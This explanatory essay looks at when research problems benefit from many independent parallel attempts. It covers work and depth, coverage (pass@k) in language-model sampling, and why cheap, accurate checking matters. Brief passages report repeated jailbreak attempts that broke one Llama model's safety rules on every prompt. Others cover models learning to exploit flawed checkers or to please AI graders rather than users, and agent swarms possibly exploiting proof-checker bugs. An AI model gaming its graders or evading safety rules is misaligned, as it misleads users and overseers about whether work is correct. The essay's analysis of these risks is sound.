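# Which research problems can be split into independent parallel attempts

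## What does it mean for a research problem to split?

Some research problems get solved faster almost in proportion to the number of people or machines working on them, even if those workers never communicate, while others move at roughly the pace of one good researcher no matter how many more join.

In machine learning, choosing a learning rate splits easily into independent attempts. The learning rate is the number that sets how far a neural network's internal values move at each step of training. A laboratory with enough computers can test a thousand candidate values at once, because no training run needs anything from another, and then keep the value that scores best. Developing a theory of why one learning rate works and another fails is harder to split, because each step depends on what the theorist learned from the previous one. The theorist picks a simplified network, finds that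 the obvious definition doesn't work, changes it, and proves something small before seeing what to try to prove next. A thousand theorists who started at the same time would mostly spend the first week repeating each other's work on that first definition.

Testing learning rates is search-like work, in which the result comes from trying many candidates and a worker can try each one without knowing how the others did. Building the theory is sustained work, in which each step uses results or understanding from earlier steps. Most projects contain both, so it usually makes more sense to ask which parts of a project split, and how far, than whether the whole project does.

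### Three ways to use many workers

Suppose ten chemists want a better battery. They could work separately, each trying to make a whole battery by a different recipe, and the laboratory would keep the best one. These are independent attempts, meaning several tries at the same problem, made at the same time without using each other's findings. Or they could divide up the work, with one chemist on the cathode, another on the electrolyte, and so on. This is decomposition, which means dividing one problem into different parts that people can work on at the same time and then put together. Or they could form a team that meets every morning and changes its plans based on what anyone learned the day before.

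These arrangements fail in different ways. Ten independent attempts succeed if any one of them does, while ten parts make a battery only if all ten work. If each chemist has an even chance of success and no one can retry, the independent attempts produce at least one battery 99.9% of the time, and the decomposed project produces one 0.1% of the time. This comparison somewhat understates the decomposed project's chances, because the problem is divided to give each chemist an easier job, such as making a cathode instead of a whole battery. The team that talks can rescue a failing part or drop a bad recipe early, but its meetings take time, and ten people who confer every morning may soon all believe the same wrong thing.

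Writers use the word "parallel" for all of these. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, an article on managing research and development, uses "parallel strategy" for rival attempts, where managers continue two or more approaches to one objective until a clear choice is possible. *Parallel Algorithms*, a textbook chapter on computing by Blelloch and Maggs, treats decomposition as a typical case. Different processors add different pairs of numbers, and the algorithm then combines the sums. *Parallel Experimentation and Evolutionary Analogies* (Ellerman, 2003) describes something closer to the talking team, with experiments running side by side towards a common goal and discoveries passing between them.

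Ellerman's model is livestock breeding as the geneticist Sewall Wright observed it. Breeders split a herd into small subherds, let each develop its own peculiarities, and crossbreed only when one subherd produces a clearly superior animal. Constant crossbreeding would destroy the variety that made the subherds worth separating. Parallel attempts can therefore range from isolation to full communication, and calling them "parallel" doesn't specify how much they communicate.

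A single project can also begin as a contest between rival methods and end as a division of labour between some of them. In *The Strategy of Parallel Approaches in Projects with Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, Lenfle (2011) uses the wartime atomic bomb project to test the management literature, in which managers choose between learning by trial and error and developing several solutions at once. According to Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, the US authorities initially backed five methods of producing fissionable material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943 as their prospects rose and fell. The material for the Hiroshima bomb came from two of the methods used in combination, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation.

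### Work and depth

Computer science has exact terms for how far a job can be spread across workers. Blelloch and Maggs define the work of an algorithm as the total number of operations it performs, and its depth as the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. The same terms apply to a research project if we count tasks instead of operations.

A hypothetical team wants to know whether a new training method helps small language models. Its project has a dozen tasks, each of which takes one worker one week.

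- One task settles the question and the measure of success.
- Two tasks, writing the training code and building a test set, can start once the measure exists.
- Seven training runs, each on a different model, need both the code and the test set.
- One task analyses all seven runs, and one more writes up the analysis.

The work is twelve weeks. The depth is five, because the longest chain goes from the measure to the code, to a training run, to the analysis and to the write-up. If nobody sits idle while there is a task ready to start, the project takes this long:

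| Workers | Weeks to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 |
| 700 | 5 |

Extra workers share the work but do not reduce the depth. The seventh worker helps only in the third week, when there are seven runs to do, and is idle in the other four weeks, while an eighth would have nothing to do in any week.

Princeton University's lecture notes *Scheduling Parallel Computations* give the general rule. With p workers, the time is at least the work divided by p and at least the depth. If every free worker immediately takes any task that is ready, the time is also less than the sum of those two numbers. The ratio of work to depth roughly indicates how many workers a project can use well, and here it is 12/5, or a little over two. The order of tasks also affects the time. In the notes' own example, two processors finish ten tasks with a depth of five in seven steps in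 one order and six in another.

Depth depends on the method, though, and a problem may have several methods. Blelloch and Maggs illustrate this with a sum. Adding sixteen numbers by keeping a running total takes fifteen additions, and each has to wait for the previous one. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the pairs of sums, and so on, takes the same work, but the additions in each round can be done at the same time, so the depth falls from fifteen to four. A research problem that looks sequential may therefore be possible to split with a different method.

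Research also differs from the model in that nobody knows all the tasks at the start. The theorist in the laboratory could not have drawn the chart in advance, because the third task did not exist until the second had failed. When the tasks are not known in advance, it can help to start several rival attempts and see which one works.

### Rival aircraft

The question of how many competing projects to start comes from Cold War weapons policy. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, the economist Richard Nelson built a mathematical model to help the US Air Force decide when to run competing projects side by side. He published the argument as a journal paper in 1961.

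The paper's example, as Scherer retells it, is a new fighter aircraft. Building and test-flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The test shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. With a single prototype, the expected total cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes built side by side, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64%. The expected cost then falls to $88 million, even with the second prototype included, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. A third prototype saves more time but raises the expected cost again. Nelson calculates that it is worth building if a month's delay costs the Air Force $1 million, and the paper concludes that people should be "wary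 in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

Scherer pointed out that Nelson had compared building several prototypes at once with building only one, and had left out the option of building them one after another. Suppose the Air Force builds one, abandons it if the test shows a poor design, builds another, and accepts whatever it has after the third. The expected cost is then $80.4 million, less than under any of the side-by-side plans, and the expected time is 65.7 months. Compared with this plan, building prototypes side by side is faster but costs more. How much is worth spending to save time depends on the value of each month of using the finished aircraft.

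The two approaches can be combined by running attempts in rounds. The attempts in each round start together, and somebody reads their results before choosing the next batch. Scherer worked out one such plan for attempts that each have a 5% chance of success, with six rounds to reach a 95% chance overall. The cheapest plan grows from 6 attempts in the first round to 17 in the last, because an early success makes the later rounds unnecessary.

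### Faster minds and more minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how a mind could greatly outperform a human one. He defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many fields, far exceeds that of any existing system.

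Bostrom claims that collective superintelligence excels at problems that break easily into parts that workers can solve in parallel and verify independently, and at problems that need many different perspectives and skills. Speed superintelligence is better suited to a long series of steps that must happen in order. Bostrom also suspects that some problems would defeat any number of ordinary minds, because everything in them depends on everything else and no step can be verified by itself.

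Work and depth explain most of this. A faster mind shortens every task, including those on the longest chain, whereas adding people only divides up the tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, suggests that a comparably fast single mind could do anything a collective can, at least as well. In the notes' example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching separately find it only a bit sooner than one would, depending on how much their search times vary. The notes allow one exception for groups whose members bring different knowledge, though a fast mind could partly make up for this by trying different approaches in turn.

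That argument seems right, but it assumes a free choice between a faster worker and more workers. Someone who can copy a worker but can't speed it up has to work out what the copies are useful for.

### Four properties of a problem

Bostrom's description combines some properties that a problem can have separately. A problem may be hard to divide into parts but still have answers that are trivial to verify, in which case many independent attempts might do well where dividing the labour would fail. It helps to ask separately how much effort it takes to check an attempt, whether an attempt needs earlier results, how long the shortest possible attempt takes, and how similar the attempts are. Nelson's aircraft shows why each of these might matter.

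The prototype flight is a checker, meaning any procedure for telling whether an attempt succeeded. Other checkers include a measurement, a proof assistant and a human judge. The flight costs $10 million in a programme of about $90 million, and the case for funding rivals depends entirely on that low cost. If the Air Force had to finish an aircraft to learn whether the design was good, two rivals would cost nearly twice as much as one. Nelson's memorandum lists cheap prototypes among the conditions that favour parallel projects, along with large technical advances and real doubt about which approach is best.

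Nelson's designs are also independent, in that work on one does not help another. Scherer found that when finishing one project improves the prospects of later ones, there is a stronger case for running projects one at a time. Learning that passes between projects while they are still running favours running them in parallel, but this supports teams that share what they learn and does little to support isolated attempts.

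The programme takes at least 40 months, whatever the budget. Even with so many prototypes that one is certain to be good, the aircraft needs 20 months of prototype work and then 20 months of completion.

The 64% figure holds only if the two designs succeed or fail independently. If both teams worked from the same drawings, the second prototype would only add $10 million to the cost, so the Air Force would pay an expected $100 million and still wait 58 months.

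AI agents make it very easy to start many independent attempts at a problem. An agent is a running copy of an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and takes many steps towards a goal. Anyone who can run one agent can run thousands, given enough computers. But copies of one model begin with the same knowledge and habits, so their attempts may be more alike than those of a thousand people.

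In mathematics, the effort needed to check a proof has changed as well. Lean, a programming language that dates from 2013, lets people write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Lean's reference manual describes a small core program that only checks proofs, so a bug in the tools for writing proofs does not make the check unsound. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a program manager who sets out the architecture of a project while people around the world "fill the holes". These people can be strangers to each other because Lean can check each person's proof.

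## How much time do many independent attempts save?

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of working, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. They produce one success on average, but sometimes produce two or three, and 37% of the time produce none. Three thousand attempts raise the chance to 95%. For any small p, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance, so if one attempt in a million works, reaching that chance takes about three million attempts.

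The chance of success is the same whether the attempts happen at the same time or one after another. One worker who makes three thousand attempts in a row has the same 95% chance as three thousand workers who make one each. Working in parallel only brings success sooner, and how much sooner depends on how long attempts take.

### The shortest possible attempt

In the simplest case the search is memoryless, so past effort doesn't bring success any closer. Someone who tries random combinations on a lock without keeping track of them should expect the same further wait after a month as on the first day. If one such search takes 90 days on average, ten in parallel take an average of 9 days until one succeeds, because they make ten times as many attempts each day. In general, k searches are k times as fast as one. The total labour is the same on average, since ten people working for 9 days do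 90 days of work.

Most research attempts need some minimum time before they can succeed. A chemist has to make a compound before testing it, and a training run has to finish. Call this minimum time t0, and suppose that the wait after it is memoryless, with a mean of m. With k parallel attempts, the expected time to the first success is t0 + m/k. Extra attempts shorten only the second part, so the speedup over a single attempt can never exceed 1 + m/t0.

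With a minimum of 10 days and a mean further wait of 90 days, the limit is a tenfold gain:

| Attempts | Expected days | Times as fast as one | Total days of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 | 190 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 9.9 | 10,090 |

Each extra attempt adds ten days of labour, because every attempt must separately take the minimum time. The minimum, like the depth of a project, shrinks only if the workers get faster. Going from 100 attempts to 200 would cut the expected time from 10.9 days to 10.45, while doubling the speed of the original 100 workers would cut it to 5.45.

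Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, tested this arithmetic on a search program that makes random choices. The running time of such a program, called a Las Vegas algorithm, varies, but any answer it returns is correct. They ran the program about 650 times on each of three puzzles, fitted a curve to the running times, and used the curve to predict the speed-up from having many processors work independently on the same puzzle until one finished. They then ran the program this way on up to 256 processor cores.

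One puzzle was to find a Costas array, a pattern of marks on a grid. The shortest run took about 320,000 steps and the average run 183 million, so the minimum time was negligible by comparison. The 256 cores were about 290 times as fast as one, and in an earlier experiment the gain was still proportional to the number of cores at 8,192 cores. Another puzzle was to order 700 musical notes so that no interval between neighbours repeats. The shortest run took 1,217 steps and the average 110,393, which limits the gain to a ceiling of about 91, however many cores are used. With 256 cores, the predicted gain was 67 and the measured gain was 48. On the third puzzle, a magic square with 200 rows, the running times followed a different curve with a ceiling of about 71.5, and the measured gain was 45.

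Truchet and colleagues point out that these minimum times are not strict. Every run starts from a random arrangement, which could happen to be the solution, so with enough processors one run would finish immediately. That would take roughly as many processors as there are possible arrangements. The ceiling on the speedup is an estimate from observed runs, and it works for the numbers of processors available in practice.

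### Attempts that get stuck

Sometimes k parallel attempts finish more than k times as fast as one. This happens when running times have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extremely long runs dominate the average.

As a simplified example, suppose half of all attempts take one day and the other half start down a wrong path and take 100 days. A single attempt takes 50.5 days on average. With ten parallel attempts, the chance that all of them start down a wrong path is only 1 in 1,024, and the first one finishes after 1.1 days on average, 46 times as fast as a single attempt. If very slow attempts are common enough, the expected time can even be infinite for one attempt but short for the faster of two. For example, if the chance that an attempt is still running after t days is 1/t for any t above one, the faster of two attempts takes two days on average.

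Most of this gain comes from comparing the race with a worker who never abandons an attempt. In the first example, a lone worker who drops any attempt that hasn't succeeded within a day and starts a new one needs two days on average. Ten parallel attempts are less than twice as fast as that worker. A lone worker can imitate a race between k attempts by giving each a little time in turn, which takes k times as long as the race if switching takes no time. So k workers can't be more than k times as fast as one worker who uses the time in the best way.

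*Optimal Parallelization of Las Vegas Algorithms* (Luby and Ertel, 1994) extends the problem of when to restart an attempt from the case of one processor to the case of many. The best time to restart depends on how running times vary, which nobody knows at the start of a new research problem. Restarting too early can be worse than never restarting. In the example with a ten-day minimum, a worker who restarts every nine days never finishes.

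### Ten thousand tries by a language model

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, which makes repeated attempts easy to study. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, also known as pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

The experiments used five sets of problems: school mathematics, harder competition mathematics, formal proofs in Lean, competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, which contains real issues from software projects. Two sizes of Llama 3 made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each issue, with tools for finding and editing code. All attempts at a problem were independent and began from the same instructions.

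Coverage rose on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Several attempts by a cheap model could also cost less than one attempt by an expensive model. Five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

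Smaller models showed some of the steepest gains. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, solved 0.27% of the competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. However, no Pythia model solved any competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect the models had seen too little code in training.

These figures count a problem as solved if a correct answer appears anywhere in the pile, whether or not anyone could pick it out.

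### Why coverage rises so slowly

If every issue in SWE-bench Lite had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, the formula would give 58% coverage after five attempts. The DeepSeek model reached 30% after five attempts and needed 250 to reach 56%. Its coverage was lower because the issues vary in difficulty. The model solves some nearly every time, so extra attempts on those add almost nothing, and it almost never solves others. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the average success rate into the formula always overstates coverage when difficulty varies.

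*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Pythia models' attempts at 128 competition problems to find the shape of the slow rise. On any single problem, the chance of still having no solution after k attempts falls exponentially, as the formula requires, so each further batch of the same size cuts that chance by the same fraction. Averaged over all the problems, the chance instead falls as a power law, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some fixed exponent b, so each time the failure rate halves, the total number of attempts has to grow by the same factor.

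A hypothetical test shows how one pattern turns into the other. Suppose the success rates of its problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. After k attempts at each problem, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If every problem instead had the average success rate of 50%, nine attempts would leave only about 0.2% unsolved. When the rates are spread out, the easy problems are solved early, so nearly all the later failures come from problems with success rates close to zero.

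Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law appears when the number of problems with success rates near zero also follows a power law and, under mild conditions, only then. A larger exponent b means fewer of these very hard problems. In the invented test b is 1, so doubling the attempts roughly halves the failures. Brown and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.43 for the smaller Llama model on competition mathematics, so once coverage is high, each halving of the failures takes about five times as many attempts.

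The same pattern appeared when researchers repeatedly tried to get chatbots to break their safety rules, except with one Llama model. That model broke its rules on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no group of nearly impossible prompts, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

A single research problem follows one of the exponential curves rather than the average. The researcher doesn't know p, so they don't know whether the problem will take ten attempts or ten million.

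Newer models show the same slow rise in four works from 2026 that report repeated attempts at quite different tasks. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* covers 100 mathematics questions, *Blind Spots* covers tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, and *CUA-SWE* includes 29 game-programming tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin) covers 69 long software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the model has to build on its own earlier code. The last column of the table gives the coverage that the formula would predict if all the tasks in a set were equally hard.

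| Tasks | Model | Attempts | Success with one attempt | Solved at least once | If equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, *Benchmarks in Leipzig* | GPT-5.5 | 20 | 52% | 75% | 100% |
| Mathematics, *Benchmarks in Leipzig* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 15% | 44% | 96% |
| Typed commands, *Blind Spots* | GLM-5.2 | 32 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Typed commands, *Blind Spots* | Tmax-9B | 32 | 55.1% | 84.0% | 100% |
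| Games, *CUA-SWE* | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 76% |
| Long projects, Zeng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56% |

Repeated attempts can change which model scores higher. Tmax-9B, a small model, solved more of the typed-command tasks in 32 attempts than the stronger GLM-5.2 did in one. On the mathematics questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right less often per attempt than Gemini 3.1 Pro (15% against 20%) but solved more questions at least once (44 against 40). It solved 19 of those 44 in at most 3 of the 20 attempts.

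Problems with many steps take many independent attempts to solve, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. In an example from the research organisation Epoch AI, a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Each attempt then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so it takes about 709 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

### Attempts that share a blind spot

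Everything so far assumes that each attempt has some chance of success. If a problem needs an idea that appears nowhere in a model's training, a thousand copies of the model may do no better than one.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 70% of the problems in a test, and no chance of solving the other 30%. Its average success rate is 7%. The formula predicts from that average that coverage will be 52% after ten attempts and 99.9% after a hundred. Actual coverage would be 46% and 70%, and more attempts would not raise it above 70%.

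Each failed attempt also raises the probability that a problem is in the blind spot. For a problem from this test, that probability is 30% before any attempts and 99% after 50 failures, so further attempts by the same model would almost certainly be wasted.

Repeated attempts at a problem are correlated in the sense that they share the problem's difficulty for the model. Bay and Yearick examined five sessions in which a small model made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems, and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly changed from one session to the next. The attempts at each problem behaved almost like independent trials with the same chance of success.

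It is hard to tell a problem that a model can never solve from one that it solves very rarely. Singh and Singh (2026) report in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, in the data from Brown and colleagues, the larger Llama model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 competitive programming problems. For any one of those problems, a success rate above about 1 in 3,300 is unlikely, but the result can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from zero. Singh and Singh also prove that a test with n attempts per problem does not, in general, determine coverage beyond n attempts, even with unlimited problems. In one case, data from 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of more than 2,600. Any forecast beyond the number of attempts tested depends on an assumption about how many problems are nearly impossible.

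Coverage plateaued on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the three easier tiers. Coverage rose from 29% to 46%, but the first doubling of attempts added 5.4 percentage points and the last only 1.5. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

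Errors in the test may explain some of the plateau, since more attempts don't help when the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. But errors can't be the whole explanation, at least for Tier 4, the hardest part. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that 28 of its 48 problems had not been solved by any model in any run before the update. The update corrected or removed only 19. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 in September 2026, so at least some of the unsolved problems had been out of reach only for the earlier models.

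A laboratory may be able to raise the limit on coverage without a better model by mixing the models it has. In the invented test, suppose a second model also has no chance on 30% of the problems. If the two sets of impossible problems are statistically independent, only 9% of the problems are beyond both models, and coverage can reach 91%. If the two sets are identical, the limit stays at 70%.

Real models fall between these cases. Epoch AI sorted all its past FrontierMath runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 problems solved by any group were solved by at least two. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other group did. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only system that could search the web. This suggests that a new source of information helps more than another model with similar training.

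Mixing models did better on the 250 software-repair tasks in *CWE-bench* (2026). The best single model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 198 within four attempts, and together with two models from other developers it solved 226. The three models had twelve attempts per task between them, so Claude Opus 5.5 might have solved some of the 28 extra tasks alone with eight more attempts.

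## Why does cheap checking matter so much?

High coverage is useful only if somebody can identify the right attempt. If only one of a thousand attempts is right and nobody can tell which, picking one at random gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A single attempt would have given the same chance with a thousandth of the work.

### The cost of a solution

Start with a checker that never makes mistakes. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p tries on average to get a success, and someone has to check every try. So

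cost per solution = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / p

The table applies this to an AI model whose attempts cost 10 cents each and succeed one time in a thousand, and to an expert whose time costs $100 an hour.

| Check | Cost of a check | Cost per solution | If attempts were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer program | $0.01 | $110 | $10 |
| Six minutes of the expert's time | $10 | $10,100 | $10,000 |
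| An hour of the expert's time | $100 | $100,100 | $100,000 |

If attempts were free, a solution would cost one eleventh as much when a program does the checking, but only 0.1% less when the expert spends an hour on each check. The expert would also need about six months of full-time work to check a thousand answers, which the model might have produced in an afternoon.

Expensive checking also favors careful attempts over cheap ones. Suppose a careful attempt costs $100 and succeeds one time in ten. With the one-cent check, careful attempts cost about $1,000 per solution, so it is better to make many cheap ones. If each check instead takes an hour of an expert's time, careful attempts cost $2,000 per solution and cheap ones cost fifty times as much.

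Sometimes people can do most of the checking work in advance. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of programming problems. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but once a problem has a thorough set of tests, anyone can check any number of attempts quickly. If the expert in the table spent 200 hours writing such tests, the tests would cost $20,000 and pay for themselves before the first correct solution was found.

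### Wrong answers that pass

Real checkers make mistakes. A checker that rejects half of all right answers but never accepts a wrong one only doubles the number of attempts needed. False positives, which are wrong answers that the checker accepts, are more harmful.

Out of 100,000 attempts with a 1 in 1,000 success rate, about 100 are right. A checker that passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept those 100, plus 999 of the 99,900 wrong answers. About ten of every eleven accepted answers are wrong. Making more attempts doesn't improve this ratio, because it adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Someone who stops at the first accepted answer will make 91 attempts on average and have a 9% chance of being right.

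As a rough rule, most accepted answers are wrong if a wrong answer's chance of passing the checker is higher than an attempt's chance of being right, so harder problems need stricter checkers. A second checker with the same 1% error rate would leave only about 10 wrong answers alongside the 100 right ones. This requires the two checkers to make unrelated mistakes, because a second checker that misses the same errors as the first adds nothing.

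*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of false positives on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with some unit tests, which run a program on particular inputs and compare its output with the correct one. Extended versions of both sets add many more tests. The researchers had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task, then ran those that passed the original tests on the extended ones, where some failed. One program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

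Weaker models wrote more of these false positives, which limits how much extra attempts can help them. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are right, it can't match a strong model that is right 90% of the time on its first try, no matter how many attempts it makes. Some of the models in the experiment could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit.

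Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the harm of accepting a wrong program against the benefit of accepting a right one. If the harm is four times the benefit, accepting a program is worthwhile only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. Further attempts made results worse because the models solved the easy tasks early, so the programs accepted later came mostly from hard tasks, where false positives were more common. Some models could make many more attempts than others before results got worse, especially when mistakes did little harm, and the researchers could not explain why. All these models are old now, but the limit follows from the arithmetic and applies to any checker that passes some wrong answers.

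The share of wrong answers that pass can also grow. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained against a flawed checker may learn to exploit the flaws instead of solving the task. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is his impression, not a measurement, but if he is right, an AI grader would pass far more of this model's wrong answers than a test on ordinary mistakes would suggest.

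### Voting instead of checking

If no checker exists, one alternative is to take the most common answer. Brown and colleagues tried this with the smaller Llama 3 model on competition mathematics. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 79.8% to 95.3%. But the share for which methods such as majority voting chose the right answer rose only from 38.7% to 39.8%.

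Voting stops improving because it picks the most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. On some problems, the model gave the right answer in at most 1% of attempts. Extra attempts raised coverage by producing a right answer at least once, but right answers were far too rare to win a vote.

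Brown and colleagues also used a reward model, a second AI model trained to score answers, and its results levelled off too. A better checker could have used the reasoning behind the answers to tell right ones from wrong ones. The researchers read 105 of the first model's worked solutions to school mathematics problems, all with answers marked correct, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them.

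### Checking each step

A checker is much more useful if it can judge part of an attempt. For example, a problem might have ten steps, with a 1 in 10 chance of getting each step right on any try. If the only check comes at the end, an attempt has to get all ten steps right, which takes ten billion attempts on average. If a checker can judge each step, a worker can repeat the first step until it is right, which takes ten tries on average, and then move on to the second. The whole problem then takes about a hundred tries at single steps.

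The ten billion blind attempts could all happen at once with enough workers, whereas the checked steps have to come in order. Extra workers can still help within each step. If 44 workers try the same step at once, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets it right, so ten rounds of 44 tries solve the whole problem about 90% of the time. Adding more workers can't reduce the number of rounds below ten unless somebody can state in advance what each step must establish, as in a blueprint for a proof.

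Checking each step also makes false positives less harmful. Suppose again that the checker passes 1% of wrong answers. With a single check at the end, only about one accepted answer in 100 million is right, because right answers are so rare. With a check at each step, about 92% of accepted steps are right, and there is a 42% chance that all ten are right.

A check like this is hard to find for most research. Lean can confirm that someone has proved a lemma, a smaller result on the way to a theorem, but not that the lemma will help prove the theorem. A worker can therefore complete many correct steps without getting closer to a proof.

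### From proofs to opinions

Proof assistants are the strictest checkers in common use, followed by unit tests, benchmark scores and human judgement.

Even a proof assistant can have bugs. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, described a false proof that Lean marked as correct. Lean can compute a value from its logical definition or by running compiled code, and the two methods disagreed for a function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the entire original string. Together, these results implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

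The bug was outside the small core program that checks proofs. The false proof relied on an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and anyone can see this axiom by having Lean list the proof's assumptions. Lean's developers fixed part of the problem in about three hours and the rest within five days. Trail of Bits still wants more independent checkers, such as lean4lean. A second checker that allowed only the standard axioms would reject this proof. Independent checkers would also protect against bugs in the core program, since two programs written separately are unlikely to contain the same bug. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of slides on automated proof, goes further, proposing that every system check the proofs of the others.

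Such bugs matter more when thousands of agents are looking for anything that Lean will accept. A commenter on Computational Complexity's post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) suggested that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might find a way to exploit one. Another thought it more likely that somebody would translate the problem into Lean incorrectly and get a valid proof of the wrong statement. Mathematicians already rely heavily on Lean. According to the same post, Tristan Buckmaster held back one result about fluid equations because Lean had not finished checking it.

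Proofs written in ordinary language need human readers to check them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model and withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that there were probably more errors to find. The three withdrawn manuscripts are less than half a percent of the total, but that figure reflects only errors found within a day. If each manuscript took a day to check, one mathematician would need about three years to check all 722.

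Unit tests are fast, but they can pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same solution. In their set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 they examined had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

A benchmark score can rank attempts as well as pass or fail them, but it includes some luck. If a thousand equally good training methods each get a score with a typical random error of one point, the highest score will be about three points too high. Measuring the top few methods again removes most of this error but requires more runs.

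For some research, the only available check is an expert's opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers shared the work of rating 135 proposals written by a model. Four of them rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. Each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, and between them they spent 90 hours.

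Experts often disagreed about which proposals were better. Baig and colleagues report that, before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair of researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were close to chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals could change a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points.

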